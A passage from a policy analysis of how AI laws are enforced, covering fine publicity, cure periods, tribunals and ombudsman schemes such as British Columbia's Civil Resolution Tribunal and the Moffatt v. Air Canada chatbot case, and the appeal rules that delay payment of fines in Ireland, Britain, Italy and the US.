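In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about inspections that led to large fines. In most regions the threshold was $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) compared what followed fines just above and just below the threshold. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, apart from the press release, so the comparison comes close to an experiment.

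After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance as one press release.

An AI authority should not expect an effect this large. OSHA's press releases reached local newspapers, and employers may have worried about how their workers would react to news of dangerous conditions nearby. Companies that buy recruitment software are scattered, and their staff may not care how the software ranks applicants. News of a fine can still reach other firms through their advisers. After the AA decision, the law firms Ashurst, White & Case and Travers Smith published briefings for businesses, and White & Case advised businesses to review every step at which a customer sees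 a price.

France gives up this effect for four-fifths of its sanctions, because the law forbids the CNIL to publish simplified decisions. There is a good reason for the ban. The CNIL (2026) lists a €2,000 fine on an election candidate who had not respected someone's right of access to their data, and being named could have harmed the candidate far more than the fine. Publicising only fines above a threshold, as OSHA does, would deal with this problem.

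Authorities can also harm firms by publicising cases too early. The CMA names firms when it opens an investigation, before it has found any breach, and if it later clears a firm, that news may get less coverage.

### Cure periods and grace periods

Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, the attorney general must notify a firm of a suspected breach and give it 60 days to correct it before suing. Colorado's new law will have a similar cure period until 2030. A cure period helps firms that have misunderstood a new duty, and the authority can get a breach corrected just by sending a letter.

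But a firm with a right to a cure period has little reason to comply before the letter arrives. The lender that saves €30,000 a year by not explaining its refusals can keep doing so until the authority notices, start writing explanations within the 60 days and pay no fine. The expected fine for a first breach is zero, however high the maximum and however often the authority inspects.

Legislators can reduce the problem by allowing each firm only one cure, ending the right to cure after a few years, and requiring the firm to put things right for people it has already affected. Under the last rule, the lender would have to send all the overdue explanations. California ended the 30-day cure right in its general privacy law in 2023. Excluding deliberate breaches from the right to cure, as Colorado does, is less useful because the authority has to prove intent.

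Letting the authority choose between a compliance order and a sanction is better still, because firms then can't count on a warning. The CNIL's president can respond to the same breach with either, and in 2025 the CNIL issued 143 compliance orders and 83 sanctions. That year, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CS1169* proposed giving French firms a formal right to correct mistakes. The CNIL would have had to issue a compliance order and offer help, and firms that cooperated in good faith would have escaped a fine or faced at most a quarter of the usual maximum. The CNIL articles in the final bill, as published by the Sénat, contain no such right.

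A grace period ends on the same date for every firm, so no firm can extend it by avoiding notice. When Britain's ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025, the CMA said it would help firms comply for three months before enforcing it, then began its sweep in July. The people affected go without protection until the grace period ends, so a long one is hard to justify for a simple duty.

### When a fine becomes a price

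*A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine for lateness. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started treating the extra time as a service they could buy.

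The CNIL's €20,000 cap on simplified fines creates a similar risk for companies. If the lender goes undetected for a year, it saves €30,000, so even the maximum fine leaves it €10,000 ahead. The daily penalty is more effective because, at €100 a day, ignoring an order for a year costs the lender €36,500, more than it saves. In 2025, 27 of the CNIL's 78 fines came with an order backed by a daily penalty.

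Neither amount matters to a large bank that saves €3 million a year. Travert (2025) explains in *Amendement n° CS1456* that the CNIL therefore sends legally simple cases against large companies through the much slower ordinary procedure. He proposed raising the limits to €100,000 and €500 a day for companies with a turnover above €50 million. Parliament included this in a bill it passed in April 2026, but the Constitutional Council then struck out 23 of the law's 84 articles, according to *Loi de simplification de la vie économique* by the CNGTC, which represents French commercial court clerks. The higher limits may therefore not be in force.

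Even at the higher limits, the bank would pay at most €282,500 in the first year of defying an order. A small fine can deter a firm like this only if a repeat offence brings a much harsher penalty. When the CNIL fined Google in 2025, it took into account that it had already sanctioned the company twice for similar conduct.

### Settlements and secret decisions leave the law unclear

All three of the CMA's decisions on consumer law breaches ended in settlement, so no court has examined how it interprets the new rules. In France, the CNIL has not published its 67 simplified decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL's deliberations in 2025* (2026) complains that firms have to infer the rules from sanctions. Its examples come from the published decisions, in which the CNIL rejected several consent forms without describing one it would accept.

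This is a real drawback, although Hogan Lovells has an interest in the question because it advises companies that the CNIL investigates. It matters least for the breaches that the simplified procedure mostly deals with, such as not answering the regulator's letters, because firms don't need a precedent to know that they must reply. It matters more for AI, where firms will want to know what counts as an adequate explanation or when software "materially influences" a decision. If an authority settles every such case, each firm learns only the terms of its own settlement.

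The authority can publish short summaries of small cases without naming the firm, and turn the lessons of each settlement into guidance. It should also occasionally take a disputed question to a full decision and, if necessary, to court, as the Danish authority did with ILVA.

### Which AI laws let an authority fine

All this assumes that the authority can impose a fine, but many AI laws do not give it that power. The table covers a selection of laws in force in 2026.

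| Law | Who can impose a fine | Maximum | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities, or courts in some countries; the Commission for general-purpose models | €35 million or 7% of turnover | No right to a cure period |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No fines for at least the first year |
| China's recommendation algorithm rules | The internet regulator and other authorities | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Usually a chance to correct first |
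| Utah's AI Policy Act | The state's consumer protection division, or a court | $2,500 per violation in a fine by the division | None |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A city tribunal, in a case brought by the city | $1,500 per violation per day | None |
| Texas's AI law | A court, if the attorney general sues | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | 60 days |
| California's law on frontier developers (SB 53) | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | None |
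| California's AI Transparency Act | A court, if the attorney general or a local government lawyer sues | $5,000 per violation per day | None |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Nobody | No fines | Not applicable |

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. The ministry can fine a firm for failing to tell users that a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, lacking a required representative in the country, or disobeying an order to correct a breach. Firms have a year without fines to learn the rules, but the maximum fine is so low that a large company could then choose to pay it rather than comply. Orders to correct a breach are the stronger tool if the ministry is willing to use them.

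Most of the American laws in the table require a lawsuit to penalise a breach, as Colorado's new law will. Constitutional limits on fines by US agencies don't fully explain this, because Utah's consumer protection division and California's CalPrivacy both fine firms themselves. An attorney general can still send warning letters and negotiate settlements, but a firm that refuses to settle can wait to be sued, much as a firm in Denmark can. In Texas, the penalty for a breach that the firm could have corrected is $10,000 to $12,000, so taking a single violation to court may cost the attorney general more than the state would recover.

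## Settling individual claims in tribunals and ombudsman schemes

Fines usually go to the state, so Hamburg's fine gave the refused credit card applicants nothing. The CMA could order refunds for the AA's customers because the company had charged each of them the same booking fee. People with grievances about AI systems often have less in common. A chatbot may have quoted one person the wrong price, while another can't get an answer about her data. They need a body that can hear individual complaints at low cost and make the firm act on them.

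Administrative tribunals and ombudsmen both settle individual claims. Tribunals decide disputes under particular laws, outside the ordinary courts. Ombudsmen investigate complaints themselves and then say what would be fair.

### A claim in British Columbia, step by step

British Columbia opened Canada's first online tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, in 2016. It decides small claims of up to C$5,000 and several other kinds of dispute, including those between apartment owners and those over vehicle accidents. A customer could bring a claim there if a shop's chatbot promised a refund of C$800 and the shop refused to pay.

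She starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that explains the law on her problem and offers template letters. People used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and a quarter of those sessions led to a claim, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved the problem themselves, though some presumably gave up.

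If the letter doesn't work, she files a claim. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Fees* lists online filing fees of C$75 for claims up to C$3,000 and C$125 for larger ones, and people with low incomes can ask for a waiver. The shop then has to respond by a deadline. If it doesn't, she can ask for a default decision, in which the tribunal generally assumes that the shop is liable. Defaults and similar decisions ended 22% of small claims in 2024/25.

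If the shop does respond, the two sides can negotiate on a private online platform. A case manager then tries to bring them to an agreement, which the tribunal can turn into an enforceable order. If that fails, a tribunal member decides the case for a further C$50 fee, usually from documents both sides uploaded. About 23% of small claims reach this stage. The loser generally has to repay the winner's fees.

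The tribunal doesn't collect the money it awards. If a shop still refuses to pay, the customer has to file the order with a court registry, as the People's Law School's *I was awarded money by the Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains. She has ten years to do this. Once filed, the order has the same force as a court judgment, and she can have the shop's bank account garnished. She doesn't have to argue her case again, and arguing a case is most of what makes a lawsuit expensive.

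### Time and money

The tribunal received 8,806 claims in 2024/25 and closed 6,928. Its total expenses were C$14.6 million, which gives a rough cost per dispute:

C$14,608,976 ÷ 6,928 = C$2,109

The figure is rough because some of the money was spent on cases that are still open and on the free questionnaire. Fees brought in C$635,000, about 4% of the total, so taxpayers pay nearly all of it. A dispute over a refund of C$800 costs the public more than twice what the customer can win. A court would probably cost more, and both sides might hire lawyers, but a legislature should not expect a tribunal for AI complaints to be cheap just because it is online.

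A tribunal may not be fast, either. Half of all small claims at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took less than 57 days, according to HiiL's *The Case of British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), a case study by Shannon Salter, the tribunal's first chair. By 2024/25 the median was 198 days. New claims had risen by 66% in three years, and funding hadn't kept up. The current chair, Lopez, writes in *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do* that a small claim that needs a decision can now take about two years, including some six months waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have finished their arguments. In a recent month of 2026, the tribunal opened 635 small claims, closed 548 and had 6,735 waiting. At that pace, clearing the queue would take about a year even if nobody filed a new claim.

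Users still rate the tribunal well on most things. In the 2024/25 survey, 80% said it had treated them fairly and 75% would recommend it, but only 51% thought it had handled their dispute in good time, down from 67% two years earlier. Only 487 of the roughly 11,000 people invited took part in the 2024/25 survey, and 71% of respondents had brought the claim, so the survey is weak evidence of how firms see the process.

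The tribunal's decisions are rarely challenged in court. There were 33 applications for judicial review in 2024/25, about one for every 50 final decisions.

### The airline's chatbot

The tribunal's best-known case is about AI. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but did not get the discount. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 coupon.

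The tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada had been negligent. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't supply them. It offered no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure.

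The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88, because Rivers made two C$10 errors adding up the fares. A quick procedure makes such errors more likely, and C$20 is too little to justify going to court.

Lawyers around the world discussed the decision, though it breaks little new ground. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman calls it an incremental development of older law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts or even its own members in later cases. But customers with similar problems can quote this one, and it discourages companies from using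 one bad argument.

The tribunal did not make Air Canada fix the chatbot or pay anyone else. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and 2% of them had brought a claim, the airline would have paid out about C$16,000 and kept about C$650,000 in fares. Individual claims therefore compensate the people who bring them but hardly deter a firm that cares only about money.

Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot conversation. Without it, the only evidence of what the chatbot said would have been Moffatt's memory. A law on AI could require firms, at little cost, to keep chatbot conversations for a year or two and give customers a copy on request.

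### A harder opponent

Since January 2024 the tribunal has also handled claims about intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. It can order people and websites to remove an image, and it fast-tracks these cases, which took 58 days on average in 2024/25. According to the B.C. government (2026), the tribunal had resolved 389 of 486 submissions by the time the maximum compensation rose from C$5,000 to C$75,000 in March 2026.

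In March 2025 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered X, the social media company, to remove a woman's image. X blocked the image only in Canada. In *Re X Corp*, Regehr (2025) fined the company C$100,000, the maximum, payable to the province rather than to the woman. X argued that a provincial law could not reach beyond the province. Regehr treated this as a constitutional question, which the tribunal has no power to decide, so he presumed the law was valid.

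X asked a court to review the decision, as CANTECH Law's *Social media platform applies for judicial review* (2025) reported. In November 2026 the tribunal reversed the penalty. The Canadian Press' *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be fined* (2026) reports that the tribunal now considers blocking the image in Canada a reasonable response.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay money it owed to one customer in the province. The order against X would have changed what people saw in other countries, and the tribunal wasn't equipped to handle that argument. In British Columbia, a judge can take a small claim away from the tribunal if the issue is important enough, according to the BC Provincial Court's *Claims up to $5,000*, but HiiL reports that people almost never use this exemption. A tribunal for AI disputes would benefit from its own power to refer such questions to a court.

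One woman used AI to draft her written arguments, which quoted paragraph 150 of a judgment that has only 124 paragraphs. Written procedures suit people without lawyers, but tribunal members now have to check the citations.

### Ombudsmen and the case fee

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charges firms for complaints about them. Banks, insurers and lenders have to belong to it. A customer complains to the firm first and can go to the ombudsman if the firm rejects her complaint or takes longer than eight weeks. An investigator proposes an outcome, and either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the firm, although the firm can ask a court for judicial review. If she rejects it, she can still sue.

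Customers pay nothing. Firms pay an annual levy and, in 2025/26, a fee of £650 for each case after the first three, whether they win or lose. Suppose a customer complains that a lender refused her without explanation, and she would accept £150. A lender that has used its three free cases saves £500 by paying her, even if it expects to win. The fee gives lenders a strong reason to settle early, and a stronger one to send proper explanations in the first place.

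The fee also makes weak complaints worth bringing, because companies that file claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds can use it as a threat. Complaints to the service rose from about 199,000 in 2023/24 to about 306,000 in 2024/25, many of them from such companies. Since April 2025 the service has charged professional representatives £250 a case after their first ten, reduced to £75 if the complaint succeeds.

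An ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable", taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. This standard helps where the law on AI is vague, because the ombudsman can tell a lender that its explanation was useless without first settling what the statute means. Firms complain that they can't predict the result. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that a firm that followed the financial regulator's rules should count as having acted fairly.

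The ombudsman's decisions can also prompt the regulator to act. In January 2024 the service upheld complaints from two customers whose car loans had included commission they hadn't known about. The Financial Conduct Authority announced a review of the whole market the next day, and in October 2025 it proposed compensation on about 14 million loans. It can order such a scheme to cover customers who never complained. Any other passengers misled in the same way as Moffatt would have needed a similar scheme.

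### Decisions that do not bind

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, if an online platform removes a user's post or suspends their account, often by an automated decision, the user can take the dispute to any body that a national authority has certified for that kind of case. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform has to take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

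Early results favour users. The European Commission reported more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and said dispute bodies overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in closed cases. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, reported overturning more than three-quarters in its first months, partly because it ruled for the user when a platform did not supply the disputed content. Neither rate measures how often platforms are wrong overall, because people who feel wronged are more likely to complain.

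The payment rules may also push up the rate at which users win. Appeals Centre Europe charges platforms €95 a case and users a refundable €5. Because users choose the body and platforms pay, a body that often sides with users will attract more cases. In Gujarat, where plants chose their auditors, the bias favoured the plants. Assigning cases at random among certified bodies would deal with both biases.

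There is little public evidence on whether platforms comply. The Act requires platforms to report the share of decisions they carry out, which at least makes it embarrassing to ignore them all. That may be enough to get a platform to restore a post, but it is unlikely to make a lender pay compensation.

An earlier EU scheme left even more to the firm. From 2016 the EU ran an online platform for disputes between consumers and web shops, and nearly every online trader in the EU had to link to it. The platform passed each complaint to the trader, who could agree to take it to a dispute body. If the two sides hadn't agreed on a body within 30 days, the complaint lapsed. Traders agreed in about 2% of cases, or roughly 200 a year among 450 million people. British Columbia, with under six million people, gets more than forty times as many claims. The EU closed the platform in July 2025.

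### India puts both jobs in one body

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* of 2023 created a Data Protection Board that hears individual complaints and imposes penalties. The board works online and can summon people without requiring them to travel. A person must first complain to the company, which has up to 90 days to respond under the rules of November 2025. The board can then send both sides to mediation, accept the company's promise to change its conduct, or impose a penalty of up to 2.5 billion rupees (under $30 million). The company can appeal to another tribunal.

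The board should be able to spot patterns easily, since it receives the complaints itself. But the penalties go to the state, and the Act gives complainants no compensation. They can also be penalized up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint. Under the 2025 rules, companies have until May 2027 to comply with most of the duties, so the board has no record to judge yet.

### Four choices for the designer

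| | Who pays | Does the decision bind the firm? | Do past decisions guide later ones? | Do patterns reach the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil Resolution Tribunal** | Mostly taxpayers | Yes | Published and often cited, but not binding | Only if the regulator reads them |
| **Financial Ombudsman Service** | Firms | Yes, if the customer accepts | Published, and firms have to learn from them | Yes, the two share information |
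| **Digital Services Act bodies** | Mostly platforms | No | No | In yearly reports |
| **Closed EU platform** | The EU, plus any dispute body's fee | Only if the trader agreed to take part | No | Barely |
| **India's board** | Taxpayers | Yes | Too early to tell | It is the regulator |

Whether the firm has to take part probably matters most. The British Columbian tribunal and the ombudsman have plenty of cases because a firm that ignores them loses or pays anyway.

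Charging firms a fee for each case brings in more money as complaints rise, which would have helped the tribunal in British Columbia. Per-case fees work best in industries that already require a licence, like banking, because the regulator knows whom to bill and can withdraw the licence. A scheme covering all AI deployers would need a register first, or it could bill only the firms that receive complaints.

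Publishing decisions costs little, and software can search them for repeated problems with the same product. This works less well for intimate-image cases, because the tribunal keeps most of them private to protect the people in the pictures. The tribunal could still count those cases by website.

A legislature can also let people pool their claims. In August 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal confirmed that the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal can decide claims for standardised flight compensation, and that passengers can assign these claims to third parties (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). A company or consumer group could then collect hundreds of identical claims that nobody would pursue alone.

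### Which AI disputes fit

Moffatt's case is the sort of AI dispute that suits a tribunal because one person relied on a wrong answer, lost an easily calculated sum and had the evidence on one screen.

Tribunals and ombudsman schemes also suit refused requests, provided the law attaches a sum to the refusal. A person whose lender ignores her request for an explanation usually has no financial loss to claim for. If the law gave her a fixed €200, a lender that saves €30,000 a year by ignoring 1,000 such requests would lose money once more than 150 people claimed. If the scheme also charged the lender €500 per case, 43 claims would be enough. The claimant would need only a copy of her request, and a lender that never answered the tribunal would lose by default.

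The law must also give the tribunal power to award money for breach of that particular duty. Until March 2025, the British Columbia tribunal could consider the province's consumer protection law but could not order anyone to pay for breaching it, and the legislature had to change this.

A tribunal suits a dispute over a single adverse decision, such as a refused loan or a suspended account, if the remedy is modest. It can order the firm to give reasons, correct a wrong record or have a person review the case. It is badly placed to decide that a bank should have lent the money.

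Individual claims are a poor way to deal with bias that shows up only across many cases, even if everybody accepts that the bias exists. Suppose software shortlists 30% of men and 25% of equally qualified women. It rejects 75 of every 100 women and would have rejected 70 without the bias, so each rejected woman has a one in 15 chance of having lost her place because of it. A tribunal that asks whether each claim is "more likely than not" true, as Rivers did with Moffatt's, would dismiss all 75. Discrimination law in some countries eases the burden of proof or compensates people for a lost chance, but somebody still has to analyse the employer's records. A tribunal that spends about C$2,100 on a dispute can't afford to do that for each applicant, but the authority can do it once for all of them.

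Tribunals and ombudsman schemes also don't suit safety risks that haven't hurt anyone yet. If a company skips the tests on a model that might one day help someone build a weapon, nobody can bring a claim. The company's duty to run those tests is to the public, and only an authority can enforce it before the harm happens.

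## Designing appeals so that penalties are paid

Legislatures in Europe and the US could not entirely remove a firm's right to challenge a fine in court, and they shouldn't want to, because authorities make too many mistakes. But they can decide whether the firm owes the money during the case and how much it gains from delay. Ireland supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there, and its rules have left nearly all of its fines unpaid.

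### Ireland's unpaid billions

In April 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* listed 35 fines totalling €4.04 billion. The commission had collected about €20 million of this, or 0.5%. The share collected differs greatly between large and small fines.

| Size of fine | Number | Collected | Under appeal | Not yet confirmed by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 23 | 20 (€3.1 million) | 1 (€0.6 million) | 2 (€0.1 million) |
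| Over €1 million | 12 | 1 (€17 million) | 11 (€4,017.5 million) | 0 |

All 11 large fines under appeal concern Meta (including WhatsApp), TikTok or LinkedIn. The only large fine the commission has collected is €17 million from Meta, which makes up most of the €20 million.

The two groups differ in more than size. Fourteen of the 23 small fines went to public bodies such as universities and councils, which may be reluctant to fight another part of the state. But private organisations, including a courier company, a credit union and Twitter, have also paid all nine of their small fines.

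Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. If nobody appeals, the commission has to apply to the Circuit Court for confirmation and then send a payment notice, which gives the organisation 28 days to pay. Sligo County Council's €29,500 fine from November 2024 was still unconfirmed 17 months later. If the organisation appeals, the commission can't collect anything until the appeal ends, as with WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021.

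According to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, the commission says that it considers none of the money uncollectable and that many of the fines depend on a WhatsApp case at the EU's Court of Justice. So the companies may eventually pay much of it, but the total is still growing. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, and Google went to court in November.

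### What a slow appeal is worth

Suppose a company is fined €100 million, has no chance of overturning the fine, and can earn 5% a year on its money. An appeal would delay payment by five years, and no interest would be added. Paying €100 million in five years costs the company the same as paying about €78.4 million today, so the delay is worth about €21.6 million. If the appeal costs €2 million in legal fees, the company still gains almost €20 million by appealing.

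The same delay on a €50,000 fine is worth about €10,800, which may not cover the legal fees. If legal costs are €2 million, a hopeless appeal saves money only when the fine is above about €9.2 million.

The Irish table fits this only roughly, since WhatsApp appealed against a fine of €5.5 million and Meta paid its €17 million fine. Companies also appeal because they think they are right, because a court may reduce the fine, or because a finding against them would help people who sue for compensation. Large cases also tend to raise harder legal questions. But when delay is this profitable, an authority can't tell from the number of appeals how many of its decisions are weak.

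### Appeals in Britain

A firm fined by the ICO has 28 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which has judges who specialise in information law. The tribunal can re-examine the facts and change the fine, which protects firms when the ICO has made a mistake. In 2019 the ICO fined Doorstep Dispensaree, a small London pharmacy, £275,000 for leaving patients' documents in unlocked containers. About 20 months later the tribunal reduced the fine to £92,000, partly because there were far fewer documents than the ICO had thought.

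The ICO can't collect a fine until any appeals are over, and appeals can take years even with a specialist tribunal. The ICO fined Clearview AI, the face search company, about £7.5 million in May 2022. The tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it decided the law didn't cover Clearview's services to foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back, so after more than three years no tribunal had ruled on whether the fine was justified.

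Appeals against the CMA's consumer fines go to the High Court. Euro Car Parks, which the CMA fined £473,000 for not answering its letters, doesn't have to pay until the court decides its appeal, according to the law firm CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket*. The company also asked the court to stop the CMA from naming it, but the court refused in February 2026, so the publicity took effect before the appeal. CMS expects the appeal to be the first time the High Court examines the CMA's guidance on calculating fines.

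Some firms don't appeal and still don't pay. The ICO offers payment plans to those in real difficulty and asks courts to wind up companies that can pay but won't. It also refers directors to the Insolvency Service, and its website lists 25 people banned from running companies for three and a half to twelve years. Most of them ran nuisance-call businesses, which are cheap to close and reopen under another name. A small company selling AI tools could avoid a penalty in the same way.

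### The OpenAI fine that disappeared

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had started training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

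The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

When the Garante opened its sanction procedure in January 2024, no authority had the lead on OpenAI, so each could act in its own country. On 15 February, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base and so became the lead authority. The Garante sent the Irish authority the breaches it regarded as continuing and kept those it regarded as finished. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which the lead can change until an authority adopts its final decision. The Garante should therefore have handed over the whole case nine months before it imposed the fine.

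A firm can use this rule to change regulators in the middle of a case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports on an analysis of the ruling by legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. The rule is also useful, because it makes it less likely that two authorities will both claim a case, or that the one deciding it will be unable to enforce its decision. A legislature could keep most of that benefit by fixing the responsible authority on the day the firm receives the formal accusations and giving the firm 30 days to object. A court could then rule on any objection before anyone spent years on the rest of the case.

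The Garante had also taken the decision off its website after the court suspended it, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Other AI developers therefore lost both the decision's reasoning and its value as a warning.

### Full review in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone, including companies, the right to a hearing before an independent court. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed on a drug company. The court treated the fine as criminal in nature because it was severe and was meant to punish and deter. It held that an authority may still impose such a fine itself, as long as a court can afterwards examine all the relevant facts and law and overturn any part of the decision.

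The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly on the European Commission's competition fines in *KME* later that year. It held that judges must review the law and the facts in depth, and can't use the Commission's discretion as a reason not to.

This rules out speeding up appeals by letting the court check only whether the authority followed the right procedure. But a full review takes as long as the facts require. If an employer is fined for filing nothing by 31 January, the judge has to check the date and consider any excuse. If the employer is fined for failing to take reasonable care, the judge has to hear the experts again. Fines are therefore easier to defend in court when the duty itself is easy to check.

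### The jury in the United States

The US Constitution's Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil suits of the kind that common-law courts traditionally heard. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned a hedge fund manager fined for securities fraud in an in-house proceeding of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that common-law courts tried.

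Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a different kind of agency penalty in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. Eight of the nine justices ruled for the FCC.

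The FCC won because its orders don't oblige anybody to pay. A company can pay and then ask an appeals court, which has no jury, to review the order. It can also do nothing, in which case the Department of Justice has five years to sue, and a jury would decide the case from scratch. Until the company pays or loses in court, no interest accrues, and the FCC can't use the order against it. The SEC, by contrast, could garnish the hedge fund manager's wages.

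Justice Thomas dissented because the companies had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) notes that the FCC's orders stated that payment "shall be made" within thirty days.

### What a federal AI agency could do

A new federal AI agency could copy the FCC's procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests that such a law should charge no interest, impose no penalty for refusing to pay, and stop the agency from using the order against the firm elsewhere. These features make refusing to pay more attractive.

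Suppose the agency orders a firm to pay $1 million. The government wins 80% of the cases it brings, and defending a trial costs the firm $500,000. If the government sues, the firm can expect to lose $800,000 plus its legal costs, or $1.3 million. Paying the order is therefore cheaper only if the chance of being sued is above about 77%. If the order is for $50,000 and a trial costs the firm $300,000, paying is cheaper once the chance is above about 15%. But the firm knows the government would spend far more on that trial than it could win.

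The agency also loses control of its own cases, because the Department of Justice decides whether to sue. The department had published no formal policy on this when the law firm FBT Gibbons analysed the ruling in *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties*. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits. Congress could also let the jury trial end in a larger penalty than the agency ordered. If the court could impose $3 million, the firm in the example above would have reason to pay once the chance of a lawsuit passed about 34%. Firms would probably argue that this punishes them for wanting a jury, though the Court noted in the AT&T case that people who plead guilty face a similar choice.

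Enforcing some AI duties may not require a jury. The Supreme Court has long allowed agencies to decide cases about "public rights", an unclear category that includes immigration, taxes and public benefits. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), it also let OSHA, the workplace safety agency, fine employers under safety rules that were not drawn from the common law. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. Lying about what an AI product can do closely resembles common-law fraud, and failing to take reasonable care resembles negligence, but missing a registration deadline resembles neither. Fining firms for missing filings is therefore probably less legally risky than fining them for carelessness.

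The law on whether agencies can impose fines themselves could change within months. On 10 November 2026 the Supreme Court heard the case of Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that the Department of Labor had fined half a million dollars over the housing, water and wages of foreign workers. The justices seemed divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The government's lawyer called a ruling that fines must always go through the federal courts "kind of the nuclear option". *How a Family Farm's Fight Against H-2A Penalties Could Be a Win*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, estimates that a decision will most likely come in early 2027. If the government wins only because the case concerns immigration, the ruling won't do much to support fines by an AI agency.

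Some lower courts have gone further than the Supreme Court. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* reports that one cancelled a Federal Trade Commission order telling a tax software company to stop deceptive advertising, although such an order imposes no fine. The writer, who works for an organisation that filed a brief on the FCC's side, regards such rulings as mistakes. An agency that expects to order AI companies to correct their advertising should still plan for a challenge.

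This does not bind the states in the same way, because the Seventh Amendment applies only to the federal courts. California and Utah can keep letting agencies fine firms directly, within the limits of their state constitutions.

### Who owes what during the case

| Authority | Who has to go to court first | Does the firm owe the money during the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's data protection authority | The firm, or the authority if the firm doesn't appeal | No |
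| Britain's ICO | The firm | The ICO can't collect it |
| Italy's Garante | The firm | Yes, unless a judge suspends the fine |
| European Commission, in competition cases | The firm | Yes, in cash or with a bank guarantee |
| US FCC | The government, unless the firm pays and then appeals | No |

The European Commission's rule is the strictest, because a company has to put up the money or a guarantee while it appeals. Appeals can still be as slow as in Ireland. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's challenge to a €4.1 billion fine that the Commission had imposed eight years earlier, according to The Irish Times (2026).

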